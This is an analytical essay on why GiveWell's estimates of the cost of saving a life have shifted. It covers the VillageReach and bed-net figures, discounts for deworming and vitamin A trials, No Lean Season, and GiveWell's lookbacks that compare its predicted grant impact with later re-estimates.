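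GiveWell tried to settle the question by interviewing people who had worked on health in Mozambique at the time, but it found few who knew the situation in Cabo Delgado. Its *Investigation of alternative hypotheses for vaccination coverage increases during VillageReach’s pilot project* (2013) reports little progress. VillageReach may have caused the whole gap between the provinces or hardly any of it.

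GiveWell never calculated a new cost per life to reflect this doubt. A donor who thought "all of it" and "none of it" equally likely would expect half as many lives saved, which doubles the cost per life from $545 to $1,090.

### The figures in order

After VillageReach, GiveWell's top charity was the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets. Later rows in the table include Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive medicine during the malaria season, and Helen Keller Intl, which provides vitamin A supplements.

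| Date | Charity or programme | Cost per life saved | Main reason for the difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | VillageReach pilot, from its own costs | under $200 | (first figure) |
| July 2009 | VillageReach pilot | $460 | Missing factor: many children would have got vaccines anyway |
| December 2009 | VillageReach pilot | $545 | Missing factor: costs of the second project |
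| End of 2011 | AMF | $1,600 | Different charity |
| End of 2012 | AMF | $2,300 | Mistake or missing factor that Sinick found |
| 2020 | AMF, one grant | $4,500 | Mixture, including better evidence and changes in the world |
| 2021 figures | GiveWell's top charities | $3,500–$5,500 | Range across several charities |
| 2023 | Nets in Uganda | $5,000 | One programme in one country |
| March 2024 | Malaria Consortium, three countries | $3,132 | Different programme |
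| August 2024 | Helen Keller Intl, several countries | $9,924 | Different programme |
| December 2024 | Helen Keller Intl, several countries | $3,101 | New model and a different mix of places |
| January 2025 | Malaria Consortium, Mozambique | $7,337 | Different programme and place |
| August 2026 | Nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | $4,100 | Different programme and place |

Few of these rows revise the row above. Most give the price of something else.

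### Testing the order of magnitude

Sinick compared $2,300 with VillageReach's $200, a ratio of 11.5. That ratio is the product of three increases, from $200 to $545 (a factor of 2.7), from $545 to $1,600 (2.9), and from $1,600 to $2,300 (1.4).

The first step hardly counts as a revision by GiveWell, because GiveWell never adopted the lower figure. It calculated that figure from VillageReach's cost per child and published its own estimate on the same page.

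The middle step is the largest, and it compares vaccines in Mozambique with bed nets. GiveWell moved VillageReach down its list in November 2011 because the charity had no short-term need for money. GiveWell published its doubts about the pilot eight months later. Sinick himself noted that experts think vaccines are more cost-effective than nets, and that GiveWell had failed to find good opportunities for donors to fund vaccines. Once the cheapest option has all the money it can use, the cost of saving a life rises for new donors, even if the estimates for both options were correct.

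Sinick's answer to this was that in 2012 GiveWell called AMF the better choice "both now and at the time when we recommended VillageReach". If so, the best available price had always been AMF's, and GiveWell had been wrong to think it could save a life for $545. This is a reasonable defence of counting the middle step, though GiveWell preferred AMF because its case left less room for doubt, and didn't claim that saving a life through VillageReach had cost more than $1,600. Even if we accept the defence, the estimated cost of saving a life through GiveWell's best option rose by a factor of 4.2, from $545 to $2,300.

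Only the last step revises the estimate for a single charity. Sinick had found a problem in GiveWell's page on nets, and correcting it gave a revision factor of 0.70. The only other single-charity revision in his period, VillageReach's increase from $460 to $545, has a factor of 0.84. Both revisions went in the direction he described, but two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

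Sinick also drew on his experience at GiveWell, where opportunities in every field tended to look worse the more he learnt. He attributed this partly to optimism and selection. When a reader asked whether he had also looked for ways charities might do better than expected, he replied that he hadn't made a concerted effort to.

### After 2012

Sinick expected the estimated cost of saving a life to keep rising, and for AMF it did. GiveWell's estimate for a 2020 grant was $4,500 per life saved, nearly twice the 2012 figure and 2.8 times the 2011 one. The revision factor since 2011 is therefore about 0.36, a much smaller drop than the order of magnitude he found by comparing two charities.

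The increase seems to come from many changes rather than a single discovery. GiveWell (2020) lists 44 changes to its models in that year, nine of which correct errors. One correction changed how the net model handles insecticide resistance, so that it accounts for the resistance mosquitoes will have when the nets arrive. Other changes lowered cost estimates, including Malaria Consortium's cost per child, which fell from $6.80 to $6.59, and the cost of a vitamin A supplement, which fell from $1.23 to $1.10. Correcting errors in the cost of malaria medicine lowered the estimate for Chad and slightly raised the one for Nigeria.

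Since 2020 the figures have shown no clear trend. A comment from October 2021 under *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life* gives GiveWell's range as $3,000 to $5,000. GiveWell's page on cost-effectiveness, last updated in April 2025, gives $3,500 to $5,500. This difference means little, since GiveWell has averaged over each programme's grants and rounded the result up to the nearest $500, so a $10 increase from $4,000 to $4,010 would appear as a $500 increase.

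The cost per life saved also varies widely around these averages, depending on the country. In GiveWell's list of grants from March 2024 to January 2025, it ranges from $3,011 in Nigeria to $9,499 in South Sudan for malaria medicine, and from $953 in Niger to $17,271 in Côte d'Ivoire for vitamin A.

GiveWell estimated the cost of vitamin A in six of the same places in both August and December 2024, using a new version of its model the second time:

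| Place | August 2024 | December 2024 | Revision factor | Part due to cost per extra child reached | Part due to lives saved per child reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | $5,843 | $2,523 | 2.32 | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| Guinea | $12,056 | $6,609 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 1.01 |
| Cameroon | $14,611 | $9,333 | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| Burkina Faso | $11,651 | $11,002 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Taraba State, Nigeria | $5,167 | $6,831 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
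| Adamawa State, Nigeria | $6,600 | $9,648 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.53 |

The revision factor is the product of the last two columns, apart from rounding. "Extra" children are those who would otherwise have gone without, so the cost per extra child can fall because delivery gets cheaper or because GiveWell thinks more children would have missed out. This cost fell everywhere, but in the two Nigerian states GiveWell expected far fewer lives saved per child reached than before, which outweighed the lower cost. The geometric mean of the six factors is 1.24, so on average the programme looked better in December.

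The average cost per life saved for the whole grant fell much more, from $9,924 to $3,101, mainly because the later grant covered different places. Niger, which wasn't in the August grant, received 14% of the money in December and accounted for 44% of the expected lives saved. Without it, the average would have been about $4,800. A donor who saw only the two averages might think that GiveWell had more than tripled its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of vitamin A supplementation in four months.

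GiveWell's record of its mistakes still gives some support to Sinick's pattern. Until June 2024, GiveWell did not fully account for people who got the same treatment from other sources. That kind of omission makes a programme look more cost-effective than it is, so correcting it raises the estimated cost per life saved.

### Inflation and falling death rates

Part of the rise is due to inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 13% between 2012 and 2020, which raises AMF's $2,300 to $2,600. The remaining increase, from $2,600 to $4,500, is a factor of 1.7.

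Falling malaria deaths also raise the cost per life saved, because the same nets then save fewer lives. In the invented example of the net charity, a drop in the yearly death rate from 5 to 4 per 1,000 children raises the cost per life from $4,000 to $5,000. To explain all of the remaining increase for AMF, the death rate in GiveWell's model would have had to fall by about 42% between the two estimates. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria death rates in Africa have more than halved since 2000, but most of that decline came before 2015. Falling death rates probably explain some of the increase, with the rest due to corrections, added factors and differences between places.

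Prices have risen by roughly another quarter since 2020, so AMF's $4,500 would be about $5,600 in today's money. GiveWell's estimate of $4,100 for nets in the DRC is well below that, though some of the difference may be because more children die of malaria there.

### Benefits other than lives saved

The whole series counts only deaths. Nets also prevent suffering from nonfatal malaria, and children who avoid malaria may earn more as adults. GiveWell leaves both benefits out of its cost per life saved, though its fuller models include the effect on earnings. Better evidence on earnings could therefore raise the estimated value of a net considerably without changing its cost per life saved. A reader made a similar objection to Sinick in 2013, saying that he had shown that lives saved per dollar had fallen but hadn't examined whether good done per dollar had fallen too.

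## Discounts on trial results: deworming, vitamin A and seasonal migration

The case for deworming rests almost entirely on higher earnings in adulthood, which are only a side benefit of bed nets. Most of the evidence comes from one experiment in Kenya, in which children who got extra years of deworming had incomes about 11% higher as adults. GiveWell uses about 1.4% in its model instead of 11%.

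Evaluators may reduce a trial result for two reasons before using it. The result may be too high even for the place where researchers measured it, because of luck or a flaw in the design. Or it may be right for that place but too high for somewhere else, where fewer people are ill. Evaluators usually multiply the result by a separate number for each reason. To allow for errors in the trials, GiveWell has multiplied the result by 95% for bed nets, which several randomised trials have tested, and multiplies it by 13% for deworming.

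### The Kenyan trial

Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, whose cost estimate had made GiveWell suspicious of DCP2, studied 75 schools in Busia, in western Kenya. The schools had 32,565 pupils aged 6 to 18, according to *The economic consequences of selected maternal and early childhood nutrition interventions*. A charity began deworming pupils at a third of the schools in 1998 and at another third in 1999, and did not start at the rest until the experiment had ended. The study therefore compares pupils who had more years of deworming with pupils who had fewer, and the average difference is 2.4 years.

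Pupils at the treated schools attended more often but did no better in tests. Researchers then traced them 10, 15 and 20 years later. At the ten-year follow-up, the group with more deworming had 15% higher earnings outside farming. GiveWell pooled the earnings and consumption results from all three follow-ups and estimated that income rose by about 11.5% (0.109 in natural log units).

Critics noted that Miguel and Kremer had assigned schools to the three groups in turn from an alphabetical list, rather than randomising them in the usual sense, and that pupils knew whether they were getting pills. The long-run results could also be due to chance. Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues, of the charity analysis group SoGive, give a p-value of 0.297 for earnings, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 30% of the time if deworming had no effect. The p-value for consumption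 is 0.058.

A reanalysis in 2015 started a public quarrel known as the "worm wars". Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015) replied in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* that mass deworming was still cost-effective where worms are widespread. Much of the quarrel was about school attendance, and GiveWell concluded that it did not affect the results on income.

David Roodman, a GiveWell adviser, examined the data and became more confident in the earnings result, as he explains in GiveWell's *Why I mostly believe in Worms* (2016). He also looked up how much design flaws tend to matter in medical research, where trials that fail to conceal who will get the treatment exaggerate its effect by about 10%, and trials without double-blinding by about 22%. Correcting for both would cut the Kenyan result by about a quarter, so most of GiveWell's 87% cut must have another source.

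### Where the 13% comes from

That source is the conflict between the Kenyan result and dozens of shorter trials. GiveWell (2017) reports that across 13 of them, mass deworming raised children's weight by an average of 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.11). Reviewers disagree about whether deworming affects weight at all, but their estimates are close. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* puts them at 0.11 kg and 0.13 kg, and only the second estimate's confidence interval excludes zero. It is hard to see how such a small weight gain could raise adult income by a tenth.

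GiveWell calls the 13% a replicability adjustment. SoGive's *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) describes it as the average effect that 100 perfect trials in exactly the same setting as the Kenyan one would find, as a share of the effect that the real trial found.

GiveWell guessed that average by asking how deworming could raise income. Heavier children tend to earn more as adults, by roughly 3% per standard deviation of weight, so a gain of 0.05 standard deviations is worth 0.15% of income, or 0.36% for 2.4 years of treatment. That is a thirtieth of the effect in Kenya. Better thinking skills or more schooling could explain more, partly because the evidence on them is too vague to rule much out. In a 2018 working document, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, a GiveWell researcher calculated what the adjustment would be if each of these were the only mechanism, and got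 4% for weight, 14% for thinking skills and 16% for schooling. The researcher chose 16%, reasoning that only one mechanism has to be real.

GiveWell's later figure of 13% combines an analysis of mechanisms with two less formal judgements. Without the Kenyan earnings data, GiveWell would have expected an effect of about 1% (its prior). The trial's estimate of about 11% was imprecise, so GiveWell raised its own estimate only to 1.4%, an example of shrinkage. Most of that 1.4% therefore comes from the prior.

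The discount can also contain mistakes. GiveWell's analysis of mechanisms produced an adjustment of 15%, but SoGive reports that this was apparently an error, because the spreadsheet listed the effect through weight as 1.2% of income when GiveWell's own inputs implied 0.36%. Correcting this changes the adjustment to 12.7%.

### Fewer worms than in Kenya

The 13% figure applies only to a repeat of the trial in the same place. Infection there was extraordinarily heavy, partly because of flooding from El Niño, so GiveWell makes a second cut for every programme it considers today. In 2016 the two cuts together reduced the estimate by about 99%.

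Deworming could still look like a good buy because the pills are cheap. If an adult earns $1,000 a year and the true effect of deworming is only 1% of the Kenyan effect, they would earn about $1.09 more a year, or $44 over 40 working years, in return for 2.4 years of treatment at about $1 a year.

GiveWell has changed the second cut considerably. Until 2020 it compared the average number of worm eggs in each place. It then switched to counting moderate and heavy infections, with a heavy infection counting four times as much as a moderate one. The Kenyan trial was no more or less convincing than before, but the estimate for Sightsavers, a charity GiveWell supported, rose from 7.2 to 11.2 times the value of cash, a revision factor of 1.6, according to GiveWell's *Summary of 2020 Worm Burden Model*. Some programmes run by other charities fell below the level GiveWell was willing to fund.

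### Whether the gains fade

GiveWell assumed that the income gain from deworming lasts for 40 years without shrinking. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that the gain had been smaller at each follow-up, and calculated that it declined by about 12% a year. Over 40 years, that decline would cut the total benefit by 60% and put most of the deworming charities below GiveWell's bar, which was then ten times as cost-effective as giving cash.

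GiveWell had said privately that it knew about the pattern and that its 87% discount already allowed for such problems. The Happier Lives Institute was unconvinced, arguing that an analyst who finds a flaw in one part of a model shouldn't loosen another part to keep the answer plausible. It also asked what purpose the data served if GiveWell's prior beliefs determined nearly all of the result.

Alex Cohen replied for GiveWell. Cohen agreed that GiveWell had given too little weight to fading, but gave three reasons why 60% was too much:

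- The Happier Lives Institute started the decline from the average of the three follow-ups. If the gains fade, they must have been above average in the early years.
- The three results are imprecise and their intervals overlap, so the decline may be chance.
- The discount should depend on the size of the result. A trial result that is closer to the prior needs a smaller cut.

Cohen illustrated the last point with invented numbers. Someone expects an effect of 0.5 and is fairly sure of it, and then a less precise trial reports 10. She should settle on about 1.1, which is 11% of the trial result. If the trial had reported 5, she should settle on about 0.8, which is 15% or 16% of the result. Halving the trial result lowers her estimate by only about a quarter.

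GiveWell published its revised calculation in April 2023. It gave each follow-up its own discount:

| Years after treatment | Measured effect on log income | Replicability adjustment | Effect GiveWell would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

The measured effect falls by 72% over ten years, but after the discounts it falls by about a fifth. If the effect declines this way, lifetime benefits are 19% lower than if it stayed constant. GiveWell gave equal weight to a declining and a constant effect and cut its estimate by 10%, the low end of the 10% to 30% that Cohen had forecast.

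A researcher who worked on the Happier Lives Institute's critique later conceded that a higher starting value was reasonable and would make the change in cost-effectiveness much smaller. The complaint about the prior still seems right. Cohen's argument works if GiveWell settled its prior before looking at the new problem and then followed the arithmetic, but not if it chose the discount to produce a believable answer, because a discount chosen that way could be said to cover any flaw that anyone found. GiveWell's 13% combines a calculation with a judgement about what is plausible, and an outsider can't fully separate the two.

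### Income gained at other people's expense

SoGive raised a different objection, that deworming might help some children get better jobs that other people would otherwise have had. A comparison between treated and untreated children would then count their gains in full, even if the region as a whole were hardly richer.

SoGive therefore counted only the extra profits of the self-employed, $41, and ignored the extra wages, $81. This cuts the Kenyan effect from 10.9% to 3.7% before any discount for replicability. After combining it with the short-term evidence and making some smaller changes, SoGive arrived at 0.8%, compared with GiveWell's 1.4%. Its estimate for deworming charities was 6 to 10 times the value of cash, against GiveWell's 12 to 19. (Both used the old, lower value of cash.)

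Ignoring wages altogether is a severe assumption, since a more productive worker doesn't always displace someone. GiveWell deducted only 3% for displacement, which may be too little when nobody knows how deworming raises earnings. But although SoGive's assumption removed two-thirds of the trial result, it lowered the final estimate by much less, because GiveWell's estimate had never depended heavily on that result.

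In August 2022 GiveWell took four deworming programmes off its list of top charities, though it still rated deworming as highly cost-effective. *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* (Green, 2022) reports that GiveWell had begun to require a high likelihood of substantial impact, whereas deworming offered a small chance of large gains. The programmes could still get grants from another GiveWell fund.

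### Vitamin A

The evidence for vitamin A is far stronger. Taken together, eleven large randomised trials show that supplements reduce deaths among young children by 19%. In GiveWell's *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, the researcher Stephan Guyenet says he knows of no other global health programme with so many large trials and so large an effect, and that only bed nets come close. In its 2026 account, GiveWell nevertheless estimates a reduction of between 1% and 11% in the places it models, with a median of 4%.

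The difference greatly affects the cost of saving a life. In a place where one in a hundred children dies each year, ten deaths would be expected among 1,000 children, and supplements at $1.50 per child would cost $1,500. Saving a life would then cost about $790 if supplements prevent 19% of those deaths, and $3,750 if they prevent 4%.

Most of the trials date from the 1980s and 1990s. Vitamin A seems to save lives mainly by preventing deaths from diarrhoea and measles, and vaccination has since made measles much rarer. Vitamin A deficiency is also less common, though its current rate is hard to measure. A 2021 survey in Nigeria found a rate of 54% using one blood marker and 1.2% using another. A dose lasts about four months in the body, and today's programmes give one every six months, compared with every five on average in the trials. GiveWell applied a further 17% discount for this difference.

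One trial, DEVTA, had already pointed to a small effect. It covered about a million children in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh from 1999 to 2004 and found 4% fewer deaths, with a range from 11% fewer to 3% more. GiveWell's median is now also 4%, but GiveWell reached that figure in a different way and gives DEVTA only limited weight, although it is the largest trial. DEVTA reported that 86% of children got the supplements, but it based this on children who were easy to reach, so the true share was probably lower. Guyenet accepts that lower coverage can't explain the whole gap between 4% and 19%. He adds that one trial in one place doesn't cancel ten others, and that supplements may do less in Uttar Pradesh.

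GiveWell also considered discounting the vitamin A results for unpublished trials, but decided against it. The statisticians Rafe Meager and Witold Wiecek had found signs that researchers left disappointing trials unpublished, and correcting for this would have halved the estimated effect. GiveWell restricted its analysis to the 11 trials large enough to measure deaths and asked two veterans of the field whether they knew of any others. Both were confident that there were none. Their word would be weak evidence about small studies, but they would probably have heard of a trial with tens of thousands of children.

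The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness nevertheless seems to have risen. In 2017 GiveWell rated vitamin A supplements from Helen Keller Intl at about 9 times its benchmark, and a 2025 grant for eight countries came out at 25 times. Guyenet warns that the two models are hard to compare and may cover different places. The drop from 19% to 4% is the difference between old trials and a current estimate, so it doesn't show that GiveWell's published figures fell.

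### No Lean Season

A programme can also fail because it no longer does what the researchers did. Northern Bangladesh has little farm work in the months before the rice harvest, and many families go hungry. In 2008 the economists Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered families about $8.50, roughly the price of a bus ticket, if a member left to look for work elsewhere. The offer raised the share of families who sent a migrant by 22 percentage points, and those families ate noticeably better.

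Based on this result, the charity Evidence Action built No Lean Season, a programme that lent people the money to travel. GiveWell made it a top charity in 2017. Evidence Action tested the programme again that year, at a much larger scale, and found that the loans had not increased migration, and so had not raised income or consumption either. No Lean Season left GiveWell's list in 2018, and Evidence Action closed it in 2019. The charity had also stopped working with the local organisation that delivered the loans, and it thought its staff and money could do more good elsewhere.

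One likely explanation is that loan officers, who had many more loans to make, lent to people who were going to migrate anyway. If so, the original trial may have been accurate. Migrating could have been as profitable as before, and repeating the 2008 experiment with the same care might have given the same result. The replicability adjustment for deworming would not have covered this problem, because it concerns what a perfect trial would find. An estimator would need another discount for the chance that a larger organisation runs the programme differently.

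### A discount as a forecast

When GiveWell multiplies a trial result by 13%, it is predicting what better evidence would show. Suppose a small trial implies a cost of $1,000 per life saved. One analyst publishes that figure, while another expects the true effect to be half as large and publishes $2,000. If a better trial then gives $2,000, the first analyst has to halve her cost-effectiveness estimate and the second doesn't have to change theirs. A donor who has learnt from the first analyst's record that cost-effectiveness estimates tend to halve should not also halve the second analyst's, because that would put the cost at $4,000 per life saved.

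An estimate that already includes a discount should therefore fall less later. If the discount is right on average, later evidence should raise such estimates about as much as it lowers them, though not necessarily as often. Suppose that GiveWell's 1.4% for deworming stood for a one-in-eight chance that the whole Kenyan effect is real and a seven-in-eight chance that there is none. A perfect new trial would then have a seven-in-eight chance of cutting the estimate to zero and a one-in-eight chance of multiplying it by eight, so the estimate would be right on average even though most revisions would be downward. (The geometric mean of the revision factors would be zero, so the ordinary mean is the one to use here.) Roodman points out that a large discount can also mean a small benefit for nearly everyone, because children now have fewer worms.

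No Lean Season's failure does not show that GiveWell was wrong to fund it. If one in four promising programmes fails completely when it expands, the right discount for that risk is 25% on every programme. In hindsight, that will look too harsh for three in every four and far too lenient for the one that fails. Judging the discount therefore requires results from many programmes.

Often nobody can check whether a discount is right. The best test of GiveWell's 4% figure for vitamin A would be a new trial, and GiveWell has looked into running one. Because fewer children now die, the trial would need at least a million children in all but a few places. The most suitable places are those where GiveWell already pays for supplements, and it doesn't think it would be ethical to withdraw them to create a comparison group.

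## Predictions compared with later re-estimates

The DCP2 error and No Lean Season are well known because the estimates failed badly. A charity whose cost per life saved came out about as expected gets much less attention, so we can't use famous cases to judge how far a typical estimate falls. We need a set of grants chosen without regard to how they turned out.

Since 2025, GiveWell has published lookbacks, which compare what it predicted a grant would do with what it thinks, usually two or three years later, the grant did. Staff put actual spending and newer research into the model and see how the estimate changes. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* says it chose the first two grants because enough time had passed, the findings could inform upcoming decisions, and the grants were large or otherwise important.

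This still isn't a random sample. It favours big programmes that GiveWell might fund again, and in at least one case staff already had reason to suspect a problem. GiveWell is also evaluating its own work. But it has published good, bad and unremarkable results, so the sample is much less selected than a list of scandals.

| Grant | Predicted | Re-estimated | Revision factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, vaccination in Nigeria ($17 million) | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.85 |
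| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria ($5.5 million spent) | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.20 |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers in three countries ($65 million) | About half of people use them | About a sixth | 0.33 |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the DRC | Child deaths fall by about 25% | About 25% | About 1 |
| Results for Development, pneumonia treatment in Tanzania ($13 million) | More clinics stock the medicine | They did, perhaps because of the grant | About 1 |

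### New Incentives

GiveWell's 2020 prediction for New Incentives is a short multiplication:

- $16.8 million at $38 per child enrols about 442,000 children;
- 33% of them would not otherwise get vaccinated;
- 4.4% of unvaccinated children die before the age of five from diseases that vaccines can prevent;
- vaccines prevent 57% of those deaths.

That makes about 3,700 deaths averted, and further adjustments, mainly for deaths prevented later in life, bring the total to 4,300.

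The actual cost was about $18 per child, so the same money enrolled about 910,000 children. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, savings by New Incentives, and the fall of the Nigerian currency, but it hasn't worked out how much each contributed. The programme grew from about 70,000 children in 2020 to 1.5 million in 2023. The $18 is an average over that growth, including areas that later grants paid for, so the first grant gets credit for economies of scale that later grants helped to create.

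GiveWell also now thinks 76% of the children would have been vaccinated anyway, up from 67%, which lowers the cost-effectiveness estimate. It raised its estimate of the risk of death for unvaccinated children from 4.4% to 6.1%, partly because of newer data on disease and partly because of a new assumption about indirect benefits. GiveWell used to assume that for every death vaccines prevent directly, they prevent another 0.5 by improving children's general health, and it now assumes 0.75. That change alone adds about 17% to the deaths averted among under-fives (1.75 ÷ 1.5), and GiveWell says it is highly uncertain about the new assumption.

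GiveWell had also put probabilities on 21 statements about New Incentives, and it counts eight of these forecasts as accurate. A common way to score such forecasts is to average the squared gap between each probability and the result (1 if the statement proved true, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. GiveWell's forecasts score about 0.30, which is slightly worse. Several of the statements cover nearly the same question, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be.

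Some of GiveWell's forecasts were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. It gave a 25% chance that clinics would run out of vaccines more than 15 times per 100 working days in late 2022, and they ran out about 60 times per 100 working days. But it gave only a 30% chance that more than 85% of enrolled infants would return for their measles vaccine, and 88% did.

### Vitamin A in Nigeria

Helen Keller Intl delivered about 11 million supplements in the first two years of its grant, almost exactly as many as GiveWell had expected, but the cost-effectiveness estimate still fell by four-fifths.

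The first version of this lookback made an unfair comparison because it used different spending amounts for the prediction and the re-estimate. It compared the roughly 2,000 deaths that $5 million was predicted to avert with 455 deaths averted for the $5.5 million the charity actually spent. At the predicted cost of $2,478 per death averted, $5.5 million should avert about 2,200 deaths, the figure GiveWell now gives. The correction lowers the revision factor from 0.23 to 0.20.

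Two changes explain most of the fall, according to GiveWell:

- Fewer children lack vitamin A than GiveWell thought. It had assumed that 25% of young children in Nigeria were deficient, and now estimates 10% to 18% in the five states that the grant reached. Together with lower estimates of deaths from measles and diarrhoea, this cut cost-effectiveness by about 60%.
- More children would get supplements without the charity. GiveWell had guessed 5% for every country, and now estimates 45% for these states. Out of every hundred children reached, 55 gain a supplement rather than 95, a cut of about 40%.

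Multiplying what remains after each cut (0.4 × 0.58) gives 0.23, close to the whole change.

Neither cut seems to reflect a change in conditions after GiveWell made the grant. The new deficiency figure comes from a survey in 2021, the year the grant began, and the 5% was always a rough guess. The re-estimate could also be wrong, since the survey's two blood markers give such different results. With the old deficiency rate, GiveWell's current model would put vitamin A in Nigeria at 16 times the benchmark instead of 9.

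The changing estimates also disrupted the program. GiveWell had let Helen Keller choose the states, and the charity expanded into five. It left two of them within about a year because GiveWell's first state-level estimates put them below its cost-effectiveness threshold. The charity says the state governments were unhappy about this, and that official figures showed coverage falling from over 80% to around 60%.

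### Chlorine dispensers

Evidence Action, the charity that closed No Lean Season, also installs tanks of chlorine next to wells and springs in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turn a valve to add a dose to their container before they fill it. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $65 million for the program. According to the charity's routine surveys, 56% of people were treating their water in 2023, compared with a projected 55%.

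In March 2024 a separate study in Kenya reported much lower use in some of the same villages. Its data were several years old and much of the collection had taken place during the pandemic, so Evidence Action ran a more direct comparison. It surveyed 69 villages in its usual way, while independent interviewers tried to visit every household in them. The independent results implied about 40% fewer users than Evidence Action's survey did.

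GiveWell's *Lookback* on this grant came out in September 2025, when only the Kenyan results were in. GiveWell guessed that the shortfall in Uganda and Malawi would be 25%, and lowered its estimate of deaths averted in 2022 and 2023 from 2,300 to 1,900, a revision factor of 0.83. Independent surveys in those two countries then found that about 70% fewer people had chlorine in their water than the charity's monitoring had indicated. GiveWell had already taken 10% off the charity's numbers in 2022, so use was about a third of its own prediction (0.3 ÷ 0.9). Within months, the lookback needed a bigger revision than the one it had reported. (Kenya's shortfall was smaller, so 0.33 may be a little harsh for the grant as a whole.)

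Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* explains how the monitoring went wrong. The charity relied on local volunteers to list households for its surveys, and the same volunteers maintained the dispensers and encouraged people to use them. Their lists over-represented known users and missed families who had stopped using the dispensers or never started. The interviewers also worked alongside the programme's own staff.

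To check the interviews, the charity had supervisors phone 5% to 10% of the households and analysts look for odd locations, times and answers. But a genuine interview with an unrepresentative household would pass all these checks. Julie Faller of GiveWell thinks interviewers also departed from the written rules when choosing households and reading chlorine tests, so that three or four biases multiplied together. Three errors that each inflate the number of users by half would more than triple it (1.5³ ≈ 3.4).

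It is less clear why so few people used the dispensers. About 30% of the dispensers surveyed had no chlorine, but some families ignored full ones. In 2022 GiveWell rated Malawi the most cost-effective of the three countries. Evidence Action is now closing the programme there, which it estimates costs $1,061 per DALY averted, above its own limit of $690.

### Bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

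GiveWell tried to measure deaths directly in only one of the five lookbacks, the one on a 2023 grant to the Against Malaria Foundation. Nobody had randomised who got nets, so GiveWell used a natural experiment, in which ordinary events happen to create comparable groups.

Net campaigns reach the DRC's provinces in different years. Each province typically gets one every three years, and few people still sleep under the nets by the second or third year. A baby born just after a campaign therefore spends its first year in a home with new nets, while one born in the same province a year earlier often spends its first year with a worn-out net or none.

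Suppose, using invented numbers, that deaths in the first year of life fell from 60 to 45 per 1,000 in one province after a campaign to distribute nets. A good harvest or a new vaccine might have caused that 25% drop. Suppose also that deaths fell from 60 to 54 in a second province that had no campaign that year. Something other than nets seems to have cut deaths by 10%, so we should compare 45 with 54 and attribute a drop of about 17% to the nets. With data from many provinces that had campaigns in different years, an analyst can check whether deaths keep falling when the nets arrive.

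GiveWell found that the campaigns cut the risk of death by about a quarter, close to its prediction, and concluded that the grant was about as cost-effective as expected or slightly more so. The estimate could still be biased if other health services tended to arrive with the nets, or if officials timed campaigns to follow bad malaria seasons. *The impact of an insecticide treated bednet campaign on all-cause child mortality* (Dolan, BenYishay and colleagues, 2019) had already used a similar method, based on the timing of an earlier campaign across the same country's provinces.

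GiveWell also paid for interviews in five provinces and sought out places where campaigns had run into trouble. Interviewees described fraud, distributors who favoured their friends, and nets used in log rafts. GiveWell had already allowed for some such losses in its prediction, and it judged that the problems were about as common as it had assumed.

### Pneumonia treatment in Tanzania

Results for Development advised Tanzania's government on supplying amoxicillin, an antibiotic used to treat children with pneumonia. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of health facilities with the medicine in stock rose from about 48% to 90%, and the government took over paying for it. The grants appeared to have achieved what GiveWell had hoped.

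But the government had asked for help because it already wanted to stock more amoxicillin, and it might have managed alone. To estimate what would have happened without the help, GiveWell looked at medicines that the grants didn't target, including paracetamol and another antibiotic. Stocks of those also rose, though more slowly. If they had risen by 20 percentage points, for example, this comparison would attribute about 22 of amoxicillin's 42 points to the advice. That assumes amoxicillin stocks would otherwise have risen by the same amount as the others, which is doubtful because the government had singled out amoxicillin.

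Adam Salisbury of GiveWell went to Tanzania, where officials told him that the government had been underestimating how much amoxicillin it needed, and that the charity had rebuilt its forecasting model. This makes it more plausible that the advice helped, but doesn't show how much, so the "about 1" in the table is largely a judgement. The officials also said that the charity had helped them forecast demand for bed nets and HIV drugs, a benefit that GiveWell hadn't predicted.

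Salisbury's review covered other grants for advising governments, including one to support the rollout of the malaria vaccine in Kenya. A presidential election delayed that project, and he thinks GiveWell should have anticipated the delay. He distinguishes it from the disruption that the pandemic caused in Tanzania, which was harder to foresee.

### What the five cases average to

The five revision factors are 1.85, 0.20, 0.33, 1 and 1. Their geometric mean is 0.66, so by this average the grants did about two-thirds as much good per dollar as GiveWell predicted.

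Noise alone could easily produce an average of 0.66, so we can't conclude from these five grants that GiveWell's estimates are biased upward by about 50%. If we treat the grants as random draws, a 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean runs from about 0.2 to 2.0. That range includes GiveWell overestimating fivefold, being right on average, and underestimating by half. With this much scatter, we would need at least 20 lookbacks to clearly distinguish an average of 0.66 from 1.

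A sixth case can change the average substantially. In 2021 GiveWell made a grant to Fortify Health, which helps flour mills in India add iron and vitamins to their flour. GiveWell reports that the programme was far more cost-effective than it had estimated, because production grew 30-fold and the charity reached more people for less money than planned. GiveWell doesn't give a multiple in that account, but if the programme was three times as cost-effective as estimated, the geometric mean of all six cases is about 0.85.

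The average also gives every grant equal weight. The dispenser grant was larger than the New Incentives, vitamin A and Tanzania grants combined, so its 0.33 should get more weight in an estimate of what happened to the typical dollar.

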